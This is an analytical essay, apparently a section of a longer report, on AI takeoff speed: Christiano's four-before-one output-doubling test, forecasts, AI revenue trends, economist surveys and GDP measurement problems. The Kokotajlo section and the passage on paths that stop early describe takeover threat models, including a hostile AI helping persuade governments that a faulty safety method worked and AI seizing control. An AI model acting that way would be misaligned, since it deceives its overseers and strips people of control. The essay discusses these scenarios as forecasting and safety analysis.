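A newer forecast concerns the time between artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, and very fast growth. On Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, 69 forecasters in 2026 expected a gap of 3.35 years, presumably after AGI, before world output first exceeded its previous annual peak by 25%. That leaves some time for moderate growth, but whether output doubles slowly first also depends on how quickly annual growth then rises from 25% to 100%.

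### Personal estimates

Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% when he proposed the test in 2018. In his reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised this to 40–50%. He put the chance of the most abrupt scenarios, in which AI becomes transformative with almost no economic effect beforehand, at less than 10%. He has since come to expect very rapid progress very soon, so even the revised estimate may be out of date.

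Yudkowsky thought a slow doubling was much less likely to come first. After his debate with Christiano, another participant described his probability as "far less than 30%", and Yudkowsky confirmed this. The argument was that the slow doubling comes first only if many things all happen: developers build economically powerful AI that does not lead to superintelligence within four years, businesses then find large uses for it, and regulators allow those uses.

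Such a list can make an outcome look less likely than it is. The conditions are related, since profitable AI attracts both investment and political support. The list also includes a one-year doubling, but on the natural reading a path can count as slow takeoff without one. If businesses or regulators prevent growth altogether, there is no fast doubling either, so some of the probability lost by slow takeoff does not go to fast takeoff.

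*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns Yudkowsky's view into a numerical scenario. Growth climbs gradually from 2026, then falls abruptly to zero in 2031 after AI kills everyone. Output never doubles within four years or within one. In the paper's scenario without a catastrophe, growth climbs to 18% a year by 2045 and stays there. Output then grows 1.94-fold every four years, so this scenario also has no four-year or one-year doubling.

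Davidson expected a sharper acceleration than any in his historical table since 1100. His best guess was that a couple of the ratios between successive doubling times would be 3 or 4, and later ones slightly below 2. His example of doublings that take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years roughly fits this guess and meets the four-before-one condition. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was ratios of about 2.

Davidson also put more than a 20% chance on a ratio above 8, and thought it plausible that every ratio would stay below 2. A high ratio makes a path fail when growth skips the range in which output doubles in about two to four years, but a path can have a very high ratio without skipping that range. If the doubling time fell from 23 years to 2.5 and then to 1, the first ratio would be about 9, yet output would still double within the four years before the one-year doubling.

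### AI revenue as an early sign

AI revenue was the unknown that mattered most to Christiano. When he revised his estimate, he guessed that general AI systems earned billions of dollars a year. Revenue has since grown much larger. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026.

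Revenue kept growing in the autumn. Anthropic's annual run rate reached about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). In late November, Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Their combined run rate was roughly $150 billion, five times the total at the start of the year.

Epoch AI cites an August estimate that puts the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year, about 0.2% of world output. Revenue would have to grow at least fiftyfold to reach the tens of trillions of dollars that Christiano said would make a slow takeoff very likely.

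The speed of that growth matters as much as its size. Suppose AI revenue adds to what people produce, as in Christiano's additive model. If the two companies' revenue quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins around early 2031, and the path fails four-before-one. If revenue triples every year, the one-year doubling begins around early 2033, and the path passes. The fastest growth at which the path passes is about 3.2-fold a year. Growth so far has been faster than that, so to pass in this model, revenue growth would have to slow before AI became a large part of the economy.

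Some slowdown is likely, because very few companies this large have ever doubled their revenue in a year. But revenue is an imperfect measure of output. Customers may gain much more from AI than they pay for it, in which case revenue would understate its economic effect. Some customers may also be replacing other software with AI, in which case total output would rise by less than AI revenue.

### What economists expect

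Most economists expect neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast US growth, both overall and under a scenario of rapid AI progress in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 while matching their current cost and reliability.

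| Group | Expected US growth, 2045–2049 | Expected growth after rapid AI progress | Years to double at the second rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 20 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 18 |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 13 |

Even the optimistic end of these forecasts is slow by the standard of the four-before-one test. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist saw only a 10% chance of annual growth above 7.0%, and the median AI expert saw the same chance of growth above 9.3%. At 9.3%, output doubles in just under eight years. A minority expected much faster growth, with some AI experts forecasting rates well above 10%.

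On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, including 14% to the rapid scenario. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, they expected businesses to take decades to use AI fully, as happened with electricity and computers. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars, and the time needed to build power plants and data centres as limits on growth. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has.

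This fundamentally contradicts Davidson's model, in which output would be growing by more than 100% a year by the time AI could do nearly all cognitive work. Karger and colleagues found that economists' forecasts differed mainly because of disagreement about AI's economic effects, and less because of disagreement about how capable it would become. Better evidence that AI is improving quickly might therefore not change many economists' forecasts.

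The survey is a limited guide to world output because it covers only the United States and about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed it. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers to correct for some differences between participants and non-participants, but could not correct for differences they hadn't measured. The median forecasts also don't show the small chance of extreme growth, which matters most for this question.

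### Comparison with the simulated results

| Source | Date | Chance that the slow doubling comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model, later timelines | 2023 | 74% |
| Davidson's model, earlier timelines | 2023 | 49% |
| Metaculus, 222 forecasters | October 2025 | 57% |
| Christiano, first estimate | 2018 | at most 70% |
| Christiano, revised estimate | after 2018 | at most 50–60% |
| Yudkowsky | after the 2021 debate | far below 30% |

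The figures for Christiano are upper limits because he gave probabilities for fast takeoff, and some of the remainder may belong to futures in which neither doubling happens. His estimates and the Metaculus forecast are close to the simulated range, but they don't independently confirm it. Christiano invented the test, and Davidson thanks both him and Yudkowsky for comments on the *Takeoff speeds report*. Metaculus forecasters could also have read Davidson's results before forecasting.

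The sources also differ on how likely it is that growth never accelerates much. Most of Davidson's simulated paths reach full automation this century, which leads to very fast growth in his model. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% even if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Davidson's two results average about 62%. If that figure applied only to futures with explosive growth, the overall chance of a slow doubling first would be about 31%.

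By the same arithmetic, a Metaculus forecaster who agreed with the 62% would have to be about 92% sure of explosive growth to reach 57%. Few are likely to be that sure, since forecasters on the separate Metaculus question put the chance of any four-year doubling before 2050 at only 43%. Many probably answered as if fast growth were certain eventually and only the order of the doublings were in doubt. If so, their 57% is comparable with the simulated 74% and 49%, but it greatly overstates the chance that the world will see a slow doubling by 2050.

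## What world output can fail to show

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that world output is a poor guide to how much time people will have to respond to AI, even though a slow doubling is supposed to give them that time. Growth might stay normal until it is too late to respond, or speed up gradually after that point.

### Losing control before growth accelerates

Kokotajlo thinks a "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI, will probably come before economic growth speeds up. He expects this point to be a period of gradually shrinking influence rather than a single day. Advances in AI would cause both the loss of influence and the faster growth, but the two may require different AI abilities, and each would follow after its own delay, so he sees no reason for them to coincide.

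AI could shift political power before it speeds up growth in world output. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A system that costs a million dollars a day is too expensive for that, but a political faction could afford to use it as a strategist. Economic change is also slow. Companies need years to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, and a major new technology can even lower output at first while firms pay to reorganise around it. Political power can change hands faster, as it did when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.

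World output could stay on trend even if an AI system were hostile, because the system might not need to conquer anything. If its developers had used a faulty safety method, it would only have to help persuade governments that the method had worked, which many respected people would probably be saying already. Output could also stay on trend because rival superpowers kept their best AI to themselves.

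Kokotajlo describes two futures in which he thinks the four-before-one test gives the wrong answer. In one, businesses take years to deploy each new system widely. By the time anyone builds a dangerous AI, weaker ones have made large profits, caused visible failures and alarmed the public, so people get the warning that a slow takeoff is supposed to provide. But because businesses deploy AI so slowly, growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year, and the path fails the test.

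In the other future, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and trains a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system outmanoeuvres its opponents, and people soon lose control. Because it is so expensive, it changes the economy slowly, and output doubles over four years before it doubles in one year. This future therefore counts as a slow doubling, although people had little warning.

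Kokotajlo prefers to judge a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether small failures have given warning, how worried people are and how many developers are near the lead. These conditions are closer to what people want to know. But by these criteria, two forecasters could agree on every event and still disagree about whether the takeoff was slow.

His main historical comparison is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Yet world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

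One commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. World population grew twice as fast between 1500 and 1700 as in the previous five centuries. The commenter suggested that the modern equivalent would be American output doubling in 15 years and then in 7, with the most dramatic events during the second doubling. Kokotajlo accepted that his example was weaker than he had thought. The example still has some force, because world output passed the equivalent of the test during the industrial revolution, too late to help people whom Europeans had conquered centuries earlier.

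Christiano was not persuaded either. By Kokotajlo's account, he expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy before a much better one existed. Davidson also thinks AI will probably add at least $3 trillion a year before it can disempower humanity. But an increase of that size, spread over a few years, could look like strong ordinary growth, although it would be obvious in AI companies' accounts. Kokotajlo agreed with another commenter that AI companies' share prices would be a better signal than world output.

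### Apples, brass and the choice of prices

Even when AI does change the economy, statisticians have to add up goods whose prices have moved by very different amounts. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates the problem with an economy that produces only apples and brass. At first people buy three units of each, at $1 a unit. Then a new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents a unit, and people buy 15 units. The price and quantity of apples stay the same.

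| Prices used | Output before | Output after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | $6.00 | $18.00 | ×3 |
| New prices | $3.30 | $4.50 | ×1.36 |
| Geometric mean of the two results | | | ×2.02 |

At the new prices, brass is so cheap that five times as much of it adds little to the total. To avoid relying on a single year's prices, statisticians in the United States and most other rich countries compare each year with the one before and link the results, which is called chaining. The American method uses the geometric mean in the last row. By that method, output would only just have doubled if the change happened within a year. If the change took four years at an even pace, the four chained comparisons would give a factor of only 1.96, so output would not have doubled in four years.

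The methods disagree far more if brass becomes almost free. If its price falls ten-thousandfold and people buy a thousand times as much, output rises 500-fold at the old prices and 10% at the new ones. If the price falls steadily and statisticians chain their figures often, output rises about sixfold. If the same change then happens twice more, it adds only 29% the first time and 3% the second, because people by then spend little of their money on brass.

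Wentworth concludes that output mostly measures the goods that technology has changed least. He guesses that the price of a transistor has fallen at least a trillionfold since 1960, while measured American output has grown only about sixfold. So he thinks past steady growth is almost no evidence about whether AI will arrive smoothly, because statisticians would value the results of a sudden jump at the low prices that followed it.

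That conclusion is too strong for chained figures, which give a good its full weight for as long as people spend heavily on it. Wentworth himself notes that under chaining, rapid growth in one industry shows up for a few years before it fades, and that is long enough to produce a four-year doubling.

Chaining has a different weakness. The economist Philip Trammell of Epoch AI illustrates it in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) with an economy that at first produces only food. The food supply grows 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music as well. But as food becomes plentiful, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth falls towards 1%. If the quartets later disappear, measured output ends up lower than if nobody had invented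 them, even though people have the same amount of food in both cases.

If AI kept inventing goods that stayed scarce for a while, people would shift their spending to them, and measured growth could remain moderate while production of everything that exists today exploded. Trammell also estimates a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently holds growth back before it has risen more than tenfold.

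Overall, he gives even odds that growth never exceeds about ten times its present rate. Output growing at that rate would not double within a year, so if he is right, there is about a 50% chance that no fast doubling ever occurs, however capable AI becomes. If growth does exceed that limit, it could be millions of times faster than today's.

Going back to fixed old prices would not solve the problem. Trammell notes that if somebody turned the oceans into orange juice, output at last year's prices would grow enormously, but the economy would not have grown that much in any meaningful sense.

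### What AI research is worth

Research done by AI is harder to value than a commodity such as brass, because a company that uses its AI to build better AI doesn't sell that research to anyone. In his reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano concluded that the same events could probably count as a fast takeoff or a slow one, depending on how we value this research relative to other thinking.

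He thought it fair to value human thinking equally in every field and to value AI's work on the same basis. Using actual wages would give AI research more weight, since he expected wages in that field to be ten to a hundred times the typical level. The most generous approach is to imagine "alien accountants" who value each activity on Earth by everything it will eventually make possible. He considered a fast takeoff fairly unlikely by that measure.

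How research is valued can decide whether output counts as having doubled. For example, ordinary output might grow from 100 to 113 over four years, while AI systems in the final year also do research that costs 2. National accounts generally value a company's in-house research at cost, which would make total output 115. If the alien accountants judged the research to be worth 90, they would put the total at 203 and record a four-year doubling that would not appear in official statistics. The official figure seems the better guide to whether the world is already in upheaval, because research that nobody has used yet changes little outside the laboratory.

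Christiano has also proposed a measure that depends less on such valuations. In the forum thread *paulfchristiano's Shortform*, he asks how much AI earns, or costs to run, before it is powerful enough to double world output every year. He thinks cost may be more reliable, because revenue depends on whether a transaction happens between two companies or inside one.

For a slow takeoff, he again expects tens of trillions of dollars a year. For a fast one, he assumes a range from $10 million to $10 trillion, with equal probability for each factor of ten. The generative AI market, at about $200 billion a year, has already passed 72% of that range, counted in factors of ten. By his method, someone who started with even odds should now put the probability of a slow takeoff at about 78%.

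A commenter objected that believing in a fast takeoff does not commit anyone to such a range. Anyone could have predicted that AI would earn at least $1 billion a year, since the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion. That is a good reason to ignore the first few billion dollars, but a weaker reason to ignore hundreds of billions.

Christiano's two measures can also give different results for the same takeoff. In his additive model, if AI output quadruples every year, it reaches about half of human output, or more than $50 trillion a year, before the first one-year doubling begins. This takeoff is slow if judged by the size of AI's contribution, but fast under the four-before-one test.

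### Paths that stop early

Besides the sudden extinction Yudkowsky describes, there are other futures in which neither doubling happens. AI might take control and build things for its own use, without buyers or prices, so no one could say whether output had doubled. Governments might also stop AI development or deliberately limit growth. Christiano once gave a probability of something like 10–20% to possibilities such as a single dominant power halting growth before output could double in four years.

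The Full Takeoff Model does not include events such as a takeover or a new policy, so its 74% and 49% apply only if nothing interrupts the path. As a rough example, suppose that once growth starts to accelerate, there is a 10% chance each year that such an event stops it. Suppose also that paths that pass need three years to complete their four-year doubling, and paths that fail need two years to complete their one-year doubling. If 74 out of 100 paths would have passed without interruptions, 54 still pass, 21 still fail, and 25 are stopped before they pass or fail.

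Among the paths that give an answer, 72% pass, almost the same share as before. But the chance that a slow doubling happens first has dropped from 74% to 54%. In this example, slow paths are interrupted slightly more often because they take longer. If very fast progress made a takeover or a government ban more likely, fast paths could be interrupted more often instead.

If the world could end early, it is also hard to settle the disagreement with a bet. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated whether world output would grow 10% in a single year "before doom". Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky doubted it, and did not want to count a rebound from a pandemic. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could not win such a bet until doom arrived.

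### Choosing a measure

Davidson accepts that output is a lagging indicator and that dangerous abilities could appear long before economic signs of them. He uses it anyway in the *Takeoff speeds report* because it is linked to military and productive power. Governments already measure it, and estimates go back thousands of years, so an unusual rise is easy to recognise. When Davidson wrote, annual world growth had last exceeded 5% in 2006, and its five-year average had last done so in 1974.

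Trammell agrees that richer countries are generally better off than poorer ones, and that output and prosperity have risen together over time. But he argues that we can't infer from these correlations which of two possible futures is more prosperous, because the two may contain very different goods. The same doubt applies to military power. This problem is more serious over decades than over the first few years of an acceleration, when people would still mostly buy familiar goods. Output should therefore be a more reliable measure during a slow doubling than during a fast one that follows it.

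World output can diverge from what AI is able to do, so Davidson reports both output and measures of AI capability but puts more emphasis on capability. Trammell doubts that any single measure of the speed of change suits every question, and suggests several for different purposes.

| Measure | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Comparing AI's economic effect with earlier transformations | Responds late and depends on prices |
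| AI revenue or running costs | Seeing AI's economic role grow before total output accelerates | Revenue depends on where one company ends and another begins |
| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Judging how close AI is to replacing people | Nobody can measure it directly |
| Number of human-level AI systems the world could run | Estimating when AI's combined thinking will exceed humanity's | Depends on how much computing power each system needs |
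| Energy use | Tracking how fast civilisation consumes physical resources | Says little about how well people live |
| Interest rates combined with what people would pay for a lower risk of death | Tracking how well off people are | Says little about what AI can do |

Trammell tentatively accepts output growth as a measure of how fast the world will seem to be changing, provided that people's spending roughly follows their attention. Christiano designed the test to capture something close to that.
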